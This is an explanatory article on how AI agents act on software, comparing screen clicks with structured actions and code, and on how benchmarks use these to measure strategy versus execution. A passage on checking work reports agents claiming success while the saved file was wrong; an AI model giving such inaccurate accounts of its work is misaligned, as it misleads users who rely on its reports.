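# Structured actions versus raw screen control in tests of AI agents: what each one measures

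## Ways an agent can act on software, from mouse clicks to structured actions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, usually one that also reads images, repeatedly chooses an action in an outside environment and sees the result. When the environment is software, the agent can operate it much as a person does, by looking at screenshots and sending mouse clicks and key presses. It can also issue commands such as `build(city=3, item=granary)`, which other code carries out. Researchers test agents both ways. Many tests of planning and strategy use commands so that a lost game will reflect a bad plan rather than a missed button. Whether this works depends on what the commands replace.

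### The loop between agent and software

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Mobile-Env*, a toolkit for testing agents on Android phones, describe the process as a repeating exchange. At step t the software is in some state sₜ, most of which the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation oₜ, picks an action aₜ, and the software moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. Agents usually also carry some memory of earlier steps, which ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Game-TARS*, a game-playing model, write as hₜ. Leaving out randomness, one turn of the loop is:

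oₜ = O(sₜ)  
aₜ = π(oₜ, hₜ)  
sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Here O determines which part of the state the agent receives and in what form, π is how the agent chooses its actions, and T is the rules of the software. In a city-building game, sₜ covers every city and stockpile on the map, while oₜ may be a screenshot of one corner of the map.

The *interface* between an agent and its task determines what the agent sees, which actions it may take, and when the clock runs. The *action space* is the set of actions available at each step. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for screen control with its Claude models, lists 17 operations, including `left_click`, `scroll`, `type` and `screenshot`. OpenAI's equivalent tool has nine. Screen control allows many more distinct actions than these counts suggest, because a click needs a position, and a window of 1024 by 768 pixels has 786,432 of them.

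The *harness* is the code around the model that formats observations, parses actions and manages memory. In each round of *GameWorld*, a benchmark of browser games by Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), the surrounding code captures a screenshot, pauses the game if the test requires it, gets the model's reply, resumes the game, parses the reply into an action, executes it, takes a snapshot of the game's internal state, and checks progress. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of agent research, treat a test result as a property of the model, harness and environment together, because a different set of commands can change the result even when the model's weights stay the same.

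The last element is the *success check*, the rule that decides whether the agent did the task. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should inspect the result, regardless of how the agent reached it. They define a goal as a set of acceptable states, so the agent succeeds if it reaches any one of them. For instance, an agent can turn on a phone's airplane mode from the quick-settings menu or the full settings app, and both count. Checking the final state allows one rule to mark both an agent that clicks and an agent that sends commands, even though they take very different routes.

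### One granary, five interfaces

*Civilization VI* is a turn-based strategy game in which the player founds cities and decides what each of them builds. A granary gives a city 1 extra food and 2 extra housing for 65 units of production, according to the fan site CivFanatics. Suppose an agent has decided that city 3 should build one. What it has to emit to make that happen depends on the interface. (The coordinates and ID numbers below are illustrative.)

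With **raw GUI control**, where GUI stands for graphical user interface, the agent sends mouse and keyboard events:

```
left_click(412, 233)
left_click(1130, 610)
left_click(1088, 402)
```

The clicks select the city on the map, open its production list and pick the granary. Each click requires *grounding*, which means finding the screen location of the intended object or control. Models acquired this skill fairly recently. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not supply coordinates on a screenshot at all. Accurate clicks also depend on the harness. Anthropic measures coordinates in screenshot pixels from the top left corner, so a harness that shrinks the image before sending it must scale the model's coordinates back up, or every click will land in the wrong place.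 Anthropic's documentation also warns that dropdowns and scrollbars can be tricky to operate by mouse and suggests keyboard shortcuts instead.

A second kind of interface gives the agent a list of the controls on the screen and lets it pick one by its label:

```
click(target="granary_button")
```

Such a list often comes from the *accessibility tree*, a text description of the buttons, fields and menus on a screen, which operating systems and browsers maintain for screen readers and similar aids. In a sample program from OpenAI, the model receives an element with the reference `save`, the role `button` and the label "Create badge", and clicks it by giving the reference. The driver, which is code on the developer's side, locates the button. The agent must still open the production list first, because the granary button does not exist until the list is open. The method also requires software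 that provides descriptions of its controls, which a game that draws its whole window as one picture does not.

The agent may instead have a small vocabulary of meaningful commands, each tied to a fixed key press or mouse event:

```
open_production()
next_item()
next_item()
confirm()
```

GameWorld gives some of its agents commands of this sort, such as `move_left()` and `action_jump()`, and gives others the raw controls. A deterministic parser translates each command into the same low-level event every time. Ouyang and colleagues allow only one command per step and don't allow commands that bundle several actions together. A model that answered `craft_a_workbench()` got an error because that action wasn't registered. An agent using these commands doesn't need to know which key does what, but it still has to watch the screen, since the effect of `next_item()` depends on which item the game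 has highlighted.

The whole order fits in one line when the interface accepts a **structured action**, an operation name with typed arguments that refer to things in the task:

```
set_city_production(city_id=3, item_type="BUILDING",
                    item_name="BUILDING_GRANARY")
```

Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, built software that lets language models play *Civilization VI*. An agent using it chooses what a city produces by calling the function `set_city_production`, without opening a panel or scrolling through a list. The tool directory Glama lists the function's arguments as a city ID, a type, an item name and, for districts, the map tile to build on. To order a granary, for example, the agent needs the city's ID, which it gets from another function, `get_cities`, and must already have researched pottery, which the game requires for a granary.

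CivBench offers 76 such functions through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server lists tools that a model can call as functions, and the application running the model passes the calls to the server and returns the results to the model. Developers therefore don't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of model and software. Zhu and Cai stress that MCP does not guarantee that a tool is safe or that a completed call achieved what the user wanted.

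Finally, the agent can write a program:

```
for city in get_cities():
    if city.spare_housing < 2:
        set_city_production(city.id, "BUILDING",
                            "BUILDING_GRANARY")
```

One output now covers every city in the empire and includes a rule for which of them get a granary. OpenAI recommends this approach, which it calls code execution, for screen work with its GPT-6 Astra model, because a single call can combine actions, loops and conditions. Similarly, a *command-line interface (CLI) agent* acts by typing text commands. Tests differ widely in what they allow such an agent to do. The CLI agents in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of phone tasks, work entirely through bash, a general-purpose command shell. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), a study of desktop tasks, restricts its CLI agents to commands made for each application and forbids shortcuts such as editing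 the output file directly.

Agents can also mix the two. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes an agent that had to change one setting in the code editor VS Code. With both the screen and the command line available, it used 12 screen actions to find the setting and 5 commands to write the new value into the settings file and confirm it. With the screen alone, it searched and clicked through the menus until it had used all 60 of its allowed actions, and never saved the right value. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows how a hybrid agent can divide a task between the two methods.

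### Format and abstraction

In the ordinary programmer's sense of the word, an agent's mouse click is as structured as a function call. `left_click(412, 233)` is a name with two typed arguments. OpenAI's documentation describes "structured mouse and keyboard actions", and Anthropic's models output their clicks as JSON, a standard text format for data. The same click can also be written in several notations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that one company's `left_click(x,y)` is another's `computer(action="click", coordinate=[x,y])`. These differences in *output format* don't affect how much of the work the agent does for itself.

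The difference that matters is one of *abstraction*, and it lies in what the arguments refer to. Suppose somebody drags the production panel 200 pixels to the left. The click at (1088, 402) now hits the map, while the call to `set_city_production` still orders a granary in city 3. The presence of numbers is a poor guide. Andrews and colleagues give this example of an attack in CivBench:

```
unit_action(unit_id=65538, action='attack',
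            target_x=13, target_y=24)
```

A structured game action can contain a pair of coordinates without depending on the screen, if they identify a tile on the game map and stay the same when the player scrolls the view. Anthropic's `type` operation takes text and no position, but the text goes wherever the keyboard focus is, so the effect of `type("granary")` depends on the state of the screen as much as the effect of any click.

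By this test, the labelled button and the `next_item()` command fall in between. Neither contains a screen position, but both refer to the program's controls rather than to cities or granaries. Screen control also has levels. ByteDance Seed distinguishes desktop operations such as `Drag(x1, y1, x2, y2)`, which specify screen positions, from device operations such as `mouseMove(dx, dy)`, which move the pointer relative to its current position.

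Code and tool calls can operate at any level, so a report that an agent "wrote code" or "used tools" doesn't establish the level of its actions. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classifies both `bot.equip(sword)` and `key_press("M")` as code-based actions, although one names a sword and the other a key. OpenAI's code-execution example for desktops uses PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the mouse to screen coordinates. An agent that writes such a script faces the same grounding problem as one that clicks directly. Ouyang and colleagues register both game commands and raw mouse operations as callable tools, and an MCP server could likewise offer `left_click`.

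The level of an action also has to be judged by what the agent itself does. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a comparison from Microsoft, describes vendors who wrap an old accounting program in a function like `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)`. The function may run a script that still works through the program's windows, but the agent's action is structured because the agent only calls the function. If the script misses a button, the error is in the script.

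### What the agent sees, and whether the world waits

The choice of actions often comes bundled with two others, and it is worth pulling them apart.

Agents also differ in the form of their observations. An agent may see pixels, an accessibility tree, or a text description of the underlying state. CivBench uses text. A query about the player's units returns each one's position, remaining moves and possible targets, such as a barbarian warrior two tiles away that a horse archer can attack. Text pairs naturally with structured actions, and pixels with clicks, but other combinations are possible. Among the agents that Hu and colleagues catalogue, Voyager plays *Minecraft* from symbolic data and STEVE plays it from images, yet both act by writing code. In GameWorld, every agent works from screenshots, regardless of the kind of command it issues. When a test changes both the observations and the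 actions, a difference in score could come from either.

Tests also differ in whether the software waits while the agent thinks. *Civilization VI* is turn-based, so an agent can take as long as it needs to choose a move. Most software doesn't wait. GameWorld freezes the game by default while the model thinks, but Ouyang and colleagues also ran a version in which the game keeps going. In that version, Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, took 6.2 seconds per step with mouse and keyboard and 6.4 seconds with semantic commands. Both are far too slow for a game about jumping over obstacles. More abstract actions didn't make the model choose any faster, which is a good reason to treat timing as a separate setting from the type of action.

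### Why both approaches persist

Zhang, He and colleagues use a calendar to show the appeal of structured actions. An agent with access to the calendar's API, the set of functions a program offers to other programs, can create a meeting in a single call. An agent using the screen has to open the page, find the day, fill in the fields and press save, and it can make a mistake at each step. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which ran 343 desktop tasks both ways, a command-line (CLI) agent took an average of 141 seconds per task. Two agents using the screen averaged 288 and 622 seconds but completed more of the tasks.

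But an agent that relies on functions can do only what someone has built a function for. Zhang, He and colleagues note that gaps are especially common on phones, where app makers often restrict outside access on purpose. An agent that works through the screen can use nearly any program a person can, but it can fail when a designer moves a button. ByteDance Seed argue that a hand-made set of actions ties an agent to one environment, because each new game needs new definitions, wrapper code and training data, whereas a keyboard and mouse work everywhere. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to design their own semantic commands afresh for each game.

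## What changes when structured actions replace clicks

Ordering a granary takes three clicks on the screen or one call to `set_city_production`. Besides saving two actions, the call shifts several of the agent's tasks to code and gives the agent some new ones.

### Work the agent no longer does

The most obvious of these jobs is grounding, which means finding the right place on the screen to click. An agent that names city 3 and the granary in a structured action can't miss the button or click the one next to it.

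The agent also doesn't need to know which menu holds the command. *From Imperative to Declarative* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2026; first released in October 2025) gives the example of turning the background of every PowerPoint slide blue. An agent using the screen clicks Design, Format Background, Solid fill, Fill Color, Blue and Apply to All. Only the last two clicks express what the user wants, while the first four bring the right controls into view. The agent must also click in the right order, because Blue isn't on the screen until the Fill Color list is open. Structured actions remove ordering imposed by the interface, but not ordering required by the task itself, such as researching pottery before ordering a granary.

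Some controls also require good timing. Wang, Li and Chen estimate that a person dragging a scrollbar makes three to five small corrections a second while watching it move. A model that needs several seconds for each screenshot has to drag, look, and drag again, whereas a command such as `set_scrollbar_pos(80%)` sets the position at once. Slow menus cause similar trouble because an agent that clicks too early may hit nothing. Code can wait for the menu and try again, which fixes the timing of clicks but not slow decisions.

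Finally, structured actions make it easier for an agent to check its work. After a click, the agent has to study the next screenshot to learn whether anything happened, and omitting the final check is a recurring failure of screen agents in *GUI vs. CLI*. A function usually returns a result or an error message, but the agent still needs to check the outcome. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) studied agents that operated six desktop applications through code, and found 581 runs in which the agent reported success but the saved file was wrong. In 416 of them, the agent had read the result back and still missed the problem.

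### Separating policy from mechanism

Wang, Li and Chen describe the change using a distinction from operating system design. *Policy* is what should happen, such as making the slides blue, and *mechanism* is how to make it happen, by navigating to a control and operating it. Anyone working through a screen has to handle both. Wang, Li and Chen's system, the Declarative Model Interface (DMI), uses ordinary code for most of the mechanism. "Declarative" means that the model specifies the result but not the steps.

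DMI has three basic operations, or primitives. With *access*, the model names a control and the code navigates to it and clicks it, so the slide task becomes `visit(["Blue", "Apply to All"])`. With *state*, the model gives the condition a control should end up in, such as a scrollbar position or a selected range of paragraphs. With *observation*, the model asks for information, such as the full contents of a spreadsheet cell, and gets it as text.

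A program first clicks through the application and records which controls each click reveals. Some controls in the resulting map do different things depending on how the user reached them. A colour square in Word, for instance, changes the colour of the text, its outline or its underline, depending on the menu that led to it. Copying the colour picker for every route would make the map too big for the model to read. Wang, Li and Chen therefore store large shared menus once and have the model specify which entry point it means. Mapping one application took under three hours of computer time and about a day and a half of human work.

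Because `visit` names controls, it is closer to clicking a labelled button than to a fully structured action, except that the agent doesn't have to open the menus first. The experiment is informative because it removes navigation and awkward mouse work while leaving much of the interface unchanged.

The test used 27 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with three runs per task and a limit of 30 steps. The baseline was UFO-2, a Microsoft agent framework that already gives the model labels for the visible controls and lets it send several actions at once. Another version added the menu map to the prompt but no new commands. The full version added DMI and let the agent fall back on the ordinary controls for anything DMI couldn't do.

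| Model | Interface | Success | Steps per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Ordinary controls | 44.4% | 8.16 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary controls and menu map | 42.0% | 8.41 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary controls and DMI | 74.1% | 4.61 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Ordinary controls | 23.5% | 8.42 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Ordinary controls and DMI | 40.7% | 5.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | Ordinary controls | 17.3% | 7.14 |
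| GPT-5-mini | Ordinary controls and menu map | 23.5% | 6.32 |
| GPT-5-mini | Ordinary controls and DMI | 43.2% | 4.43 |

A step here is one call to the model, and the framework uses three steps on every task regardless of the interface. More than 61% of the successful DMI runs took four steps, which leaves a single call for the task itself. On the tasks that GPT-5 solved under all three conditions, the average still fell from 7.94 steps to 4.60, so a different mix of tasks doesn't explain the reduction. GPT-5 benefited from no longer having to navigate the menus, while the map on its own didn't help it.

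With ordinary controls, GPT-5 failed 45 of its 81 runs, and Wang, Li and Chen attribute 21 of those failures to mechanism and 24 to policy. With DMI it failed 21, of which 4 were mechanism and 17 policy. Policy failures also fell, then, even though they made up 81% of the remaining failures, the share that Wang, Li and Chen emphasise. They explain the fall by saying that a model makes more mistakes of meaning when it also has to attend to the menus. If that is right, clumsy controls can worsen an agent's judgment as well as hide it. The evidence is thin, because there were only 27 tasks and the sorting of failures relied partly on the model's own summary of its reasoning.

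A model using DMI can still misunderstand what a control does. In Word's Find and Replace dialog, for example, the subscript setting applies to the entire field, not just the selected text. Misunderstandings of this kind caused more than a quarter of the remaining failures. DMI doesn't help with freehand drawing either, or with programs that don't provide descriptions of their controls.

### Work the agent takes on

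A list of functions may show every option at once, while a menu shows a few at a time. Word, Excel and PowerPoint each have more than 5,000 controls, many with names like "Color", "Settings" or "OK". Wang, Li and Chen cut the default map to 1,000 to 2,000 controls per application, kept the menu structure so that the model could tell one "Color" from another, and added a command for requesting more. Even the shortened map uses 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. In Wu and colleagues' study, agents that used applications through their programming libraries spent 24% to 36% of their input tokens finding out which operations existed and how to call them.

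An agent may also lack a command it needs. Wu and colleagues had the same model attempt 368 tasks with each of two automatically generated sets of commands. It succeeded on 72.3% of the tasks with one set and 17.4% with the other. Missing commands accounted for 98.7% of the failures with the weaker set. A low score with structured actions can therefore be due mostly to the list of actions rather than the agent.

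Structured actions may also require values that a screen fills in by default. A print dialog usually opens with a printer, a paper size and one copy already chosen, but a print function may require the caller to supply all three. The current selection works as a default too. The Bold button acts on whatever text the user has selected, while the caller of a function has to specify which paragraph to change.

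How much work a function leaves to the agent depends on how it was designed. Wu and colleagues tested agents on two versions of the mapping program QGIS, both of which offered structured commands, with better ones in the newer version. One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP, in bands of equal width. In version 3.10, the agent had to work out eleven bands and assemble them through a long series of calls, and it failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. Version 3.44 has an operation that produces all the bands from a single width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues picked this example because it is striking, but Claude Haiku 4.5's overall success rate on QGIS tasks also rose between the two versions, from 33% to 65%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked.

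The agent also has to ask for information. A player can notice an empty treasury or an approaching enemy on a game screen without looking for either. An agent using a text interface may learn of them only if it suspects there is something to find and sends the right query. Agents in CivBench sometimes failed to query available information. Wu and colleagues tested how much such queries matter by telling an agent not to use any command that reads a document's state, while still allowing every editing command. Its success rate dropped from 72.3% to 60.3%.

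Sometimes an agent can't read a value directly. QGIS has a command that sets the angle of a fill symbol but none that reads it, so an agent must search the symbol's layers to find the value. DMI handles part of this problem by including shortened text from table cells in every prompt, whether or not the model requests it.

### How small errors accumulate

A simple calculation shows why the number of actions matters so much. The reliability figures in it are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Suppose a decision takes six clicks, as the blue background does, and each click works 98% of the time. Suppose also that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Then:

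- one decision succeeds with probability 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89
- thirty decisions, or 180 clicks, succeed with probability 0.98¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.026
- thirty structured actions that each work 99.5% of the time succeed with probability 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86

An agent could make the same thirty choices in both cases and finish 2.6% of the time with 180 screen actions that are each 98% reliable, or 86% of the time with 30 structured actions that are each 99.5% reliable. Having fewer actions matters slightly more than having more reliable ones. Thirty actions at 98% would succeed 55% of the time, while 180 actions at 99.5% would succeed 41% of the time.

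Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same reasoning into a formula for how long a task can get. If each step works with probability p, the chance of success falls to s after about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. Setting s to one half gives 34 clicks at 98%, which is fewer than six decisions. For structured actions at 99.5% it gives 138 decisions.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its misclicks, and that the repairs take no extra clicks. The rate of lasting errors then falls from 2% to 0.2% per click, and the click route succeeds 0.998¹⁸⁰ ≈ 70% of the time.

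| Share of errors repaired | 180 clicks at 98% | 30 structured actions at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 86% |
| Half | 16% | 93% |
| Nine in ten | 70% | 98.5% |

An agent with 98% accuracy would make between three and four misclicks, on average, in 180 clicks. At 99% accuracy, it would still make about two, and without repairing errors it would finish only 16% of the time. To finish 70% of the time without repairs, it would need 99.8% accuracy. Some error is almost certain in a long task, so the result depends mostly on what the agent does afterwards.

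Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, reach the same conclusion with a model in which an error doesn't end the task immediately. At each step, a run that is going well has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error. Halving the error rate without adding recovery would raise survival only to about 31%. These numbers are also illustrative.

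### How well agents recover

Real errors aren't independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Agents can do better or worse on long tasks than independence predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) chained together up to 20 subtasks, all done through structured calls. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks on their own, which predicts about 35% for a full chain, but it passed 72.7% of the chains. Part of the difference arose because the marking skipped some intermediate results, and part because a model that copes with the start of a chain tends to cope with the rest. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, Qwen3 30B passed 22% of long tasks, when its results on short ones predicted 33%. One cause of such shortfalls may be that a mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues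 planted mistakes in models' earlier answers and found that the models then made more mistakes, although models that reason before answering largely avoided this.

The assumption that agents repair nine misclicks in ten also needs checking, since it looks far too generous at first sight. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs of computer-use agents and put each agent back into its own run, between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive mistake. GPT 5.5 then completed the task 21.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 23.7%. If agents repaired only 22% of misclicks, the click route in the calculation above would succeed about 6% of the time.

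But these were mostly not misclicks. Only 19% of the decisive mistakes were slips of execution, and the rest were misreadings of the screen, bad plans, and decisions to stop at the wrong time. They were also the hard cases, because Hu, Li and colleagues looked for mistakes that the agent hadn't undone, which excluded anything it fixed on the spot. A misclick tends to show in the next screenshot, whereas a bad plan can look fine for many steps. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found planning mistakes much harder to recover from than slips of execution. They also found that delay makes recovery harder. One model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over right after a mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. These results don't give a repair rate for misclicks, but they suggest it is well above 22%.

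Agents could probably recover from going off course more often than they do. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, led agents off course and measured whether they got back to the earlier state. Without prompting, the agents rarely tried. Telling them to go back and showing them the target raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Adding such recovery attempts to full tasks helped some models slightly and seemed to hurt others, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

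Structured actions don't necessarily make errors easier to notice. An interface that rejects a misspelled building name will still confirm an order for a granary in the wrong city. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials but a wrong value that looked plausible in only 59%. In their own study, Claude annotated 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

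### What a click conflates

An agent that notices a problem still has to work out what went wrong, and so does a researcher reading the log. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, July 2026), a paper about a tool for controlling Mac applications, argues that clicking by screenshot makes this difficult because it merges three separate questions: which object the agent meant, which physical action it should have used, and what would show that the action worked.

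Suppose an agent needs to order a granary. It clicks at (1088, 402), but the city still appears to be building a warrior. The log contains the coordinates and two screenshots. The agent may have chosen the wrong item, or chosen the granary and misjudged its position. It may have worked from an old screenshot, or the harness may have scaled the coordinates badly. Another window may have had the focus, or the game may have failed to register the click. The order may even have gone through, and the agent may have misread the screen. Only choosing the wrong item is a mistake about what to build, but all of these look like a click that did nothing.

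Liu and colleagues' tool, Tactile, splits the process into four stages. It *observes* by listing the controls that the application exposes and any text it can recognise on the screen. The agent *grounds* its choice by picking a target from that list, such as an enabled Send button. The tool *acts* by pressing the button through the operating system if it can, and otherwise by clicking on its position. It then *verifies* the result by checking for the expected change, such as a closed dialog. Tactile logs each stage, so a developer can tell whether the target was missing from the list, the agent overlooked it, or the agent chose it correctly but the tool failed to press it.

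With Tactile, the success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent on a set of Mac tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was ten percentage points where applications described their controls well and about half that where they didn't. Liu and colleagues also report gains for three other agents, but for those they took the best result on each task from three settings, two of them with Tactile, and compared it with the result from a single setting without Tactile. The extra attempts alone would produce some improvement. Liu and colleagues give examples of how the logs are useful but did not measure whether people diagnose failures more accurately with them.

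A structured action partly separates the agent's choice from its physical execution. `set_city_production(city_id=3, ...)` specifies the city and building the agent meant, and code carries out the action. If the log shows city 4 instead, the agent chose the wrong city rather than misclicking. The call alone doesn't show whether the action worked. Liu and colleagues note that some applications give no reliable sign of this, so the agent may be unable to tell whether the action succeeded, failed or is still in progress.

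## The argument that structured actions isolate strategic competence

An agent using structured actions can't miss a button, so many designers of planning tests treat its score as a measure of *strategic competence*, the skill of choosing good goals, plans and actions when the state is known and execution is reliable. They want to measure this separately from *execution skill*, the skill of reading the state from the screen and carrying out a chosen action through the available controls.

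The argument has four premises:

1. Success depends on strategy and execution, and it is possible to tell the two apart.
2. A structured interface removes the demand for execution skill.
3. The interface supplies no strategy of its own.
4. What remains is the strategic competence that the designers wanted to measure.

A hypothetical example shows the argument's appeal. Suppose two agents each win 30% of their games when using a mouse. The first finds a winning plan in 40% of games and carries out three quarters of those plans correctly. The second finds a winning plan in 75% of games but carries out only 40% of those plans correctly. With an interface that carries out every plan correctly, the first agent would win 40% of its games and the second 75%.

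He, Jain and colleagues (2026) note that agents struggle with the full complexity of a *Civilization*-style game. They present *YC-Bench*, in which a model runs a simulated startup for a year, as one of a group of simulations that "isolate specific aspects of strategic decision-making". In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) write that when an agent fails on a website or in an operating system, the cause may be its perception or a brittle interface as much as its planning. Their own test, 50 puzzles on tasks such as stacking blocks and assigning hospital beds, "trades realism for an explicit transition model", a formal description of the rules that lets a program check every action.

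*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models write programs that play games. By default, the benchmark replaces the model's perception code with a correct, hand-built module, called an *oracle component*, to measure strategic reasoning "in isolation".

### Where strategy ends and execution begins

The first premise is easy to accept in chess, because moving the pieces isn't part of the skill. People play by post, and a player who can't lift the pieces can tell an assistant where to put them. An interface that accepts `move("Nf3")` therefore removes no part of the skill.

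The argument is harder to apply to *StarCraft II*, a real-time strategy game in which players build bases and command large armies. The best players issue several commands a second, and pulling a wounded unit out of a fight or aiming ten units at one target can decide a battle. Most players would count this kind of control as part of being good at the game, so a designer who removes it changes the skill being tested.

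Designers of text interfaces meant to test strategy in StarCraft II differ on whether strategy includes low-level control. TextStarCraft II, an interface for language models, leaves control of individual units to scripts. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a move away from micro-management that reframes the game as a high-level strategic challenge. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) presents an interface that keeps the full set of low-level actions, on the grounds that this preserves the game's strategic depth.

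*TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a strategy game built for language models, takes a middle position in which the model decides which enemy each unit attacks and the game engine works out the route and the damage. One game shows how much those choices can matter. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both opened with only marauders, a long-range infantry unit. By turn 60 Gemini had built four and Astra seven, yet Gemini had killed six and lost one, because it fired from high ground and aimed three marauders at the same target. Gemini went on to win, though Astra won the other nine games between them. If a script had chosen the targets for both sides, Gemini's advantage would have disappeared, and Astra's larger army might have won.

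Removing time limits raises the same problem. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) includes a turn-based mode with unlimited thinking time, to separate planning from response time. In that mode, the reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking rated 371 points above Kimi-K2-Instruct, which answers without extended reasoning. This is a fair measure of judgment for games without time pressure, but in real-time games long deliberation puts a player at a disadvantage, so playing well includes knowing when to stop thinking.

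The definition of strategic competence has a deeper difficulty, because it assumes reliable execution, and the best plan may depend on how reliable the agent is. Suppose an ambitious attack takes 40 commands and wins 80% of the time if they all work. A simple defence takes 5 commands and wins 60% of the time if they all work. One failed command ruins either plan. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

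| Reliability of each command | Attack wins | Defence wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 65% | 59% |
| 98% | 36% | 54% |

The attack is the better choice if more than about 99.2% of an agent's commands work; otherwise the defence is better. An agent that attacks when it has structured actions and defends when it has a mouse has chosen well both times. Its score with structured actions does not show whether it would know to defend with a mouse.

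Clumsy controls may also worsen the planning itself, as Wang, Li and Chen's Office experiment suggested. The agent in the example, which wins 30% of its games, might therefore find a winning plan more often without the mouse, and its new score would overstate how well it plans when using one.

### Failures that remain without a screen

The second premise is that structured actions remove the need for execution skill. Artiles and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this premise and a clear exception to it.

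Artiles and colleagues ran a tournament of 900 games among 18 models. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 4. To check whether weak models were misreading the text, they gave nine of the models a quiz of 200 questions about real positions, such as how many soldiers the player has or which units could attack a given enemy without moving. All nine scored between 96% and 100%. They conclude that "the bottlenecks in current models are strategic, not perceptual".

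This is doubtful for Haiku. It scored 97% on the quiz, but with extended thinking on, and it played the tournament with it off. More importantly, when Artiles and colleagues sorted the records of play into ten types, 92 of Haiku's 100 games were of a type they call "order errors and delayed army". In about 95% of the games of that type, at least a fifth of the turns carried a warning that an order had failed. Haiku struggled to issue orders that the game would accept, even though it didn't have to control a screen. Among the other 17 models, only 5 of 1,700 records were of this type. The premise therefore looks reasonable for most of the models but wrong for the weakest.

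An agent can also issue a valid order that doesn't follow from what it has worked out. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a correct algorithm for a problem but fails to follow it when solving the problem itself. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a direct test in which Gemma 2 27B had to calculate a score for each of several options and then choose the option with the highest score. The researchers checked the two steps separately and found that the model could calculate the scores correctly and still choose the wrong option.

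### A gap between beliefs and actions

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such a gap inside the models. They used three kinds of game in which the players lack an important fact:

- In *repeated matrix games*, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, for up to 30 rounds. The prompt states what every combination pays. The hidden fact is how often the opponent plays each letter.
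- In *Generalized Kuhn Poker*, three players each hold one of 20 numbered cards and bet for up to three rounds. The hidden facts are the other players' cards.
- In *The Chameleon*, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word, and the others don't know who the chameleon is.

These games have no screen. The model replies with a letter, a bet or a word, which is about as simple as an action can be.

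The researchers used two methods to estimate what information the models had. For the *verbal probe*, they asked the model directly for a hidden fact, such as the opponent's chances of playing A and B. The *internal probe* is a simple linear formula trained to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal activity just before it acts. Internal probes require access to the model's internals, so the main experiments used three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The internal probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden quantities tested.

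In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues then asked how much a player could earn by acting on these estimates. If b(a′) is the estimated probability that the opponent plays a′, and u(a, a′) is the payoff from answering it with a, the best action is

a\* = argmaxₐ Σₐ′ b(a′) u(a, a′)

With two letters, this means calculating two averages and picking the larger. Doing this with the internal probe's estimate earned more than Llama's own play in about 95% of games. That share includes games where the gain was tiny, but the overall loss from Llama's own play was large. Its choices closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the gap that remained.

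Part of the problem was the model's bias toward the letter A. The model often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. The bias toward A remained even when the researchers listed B first.

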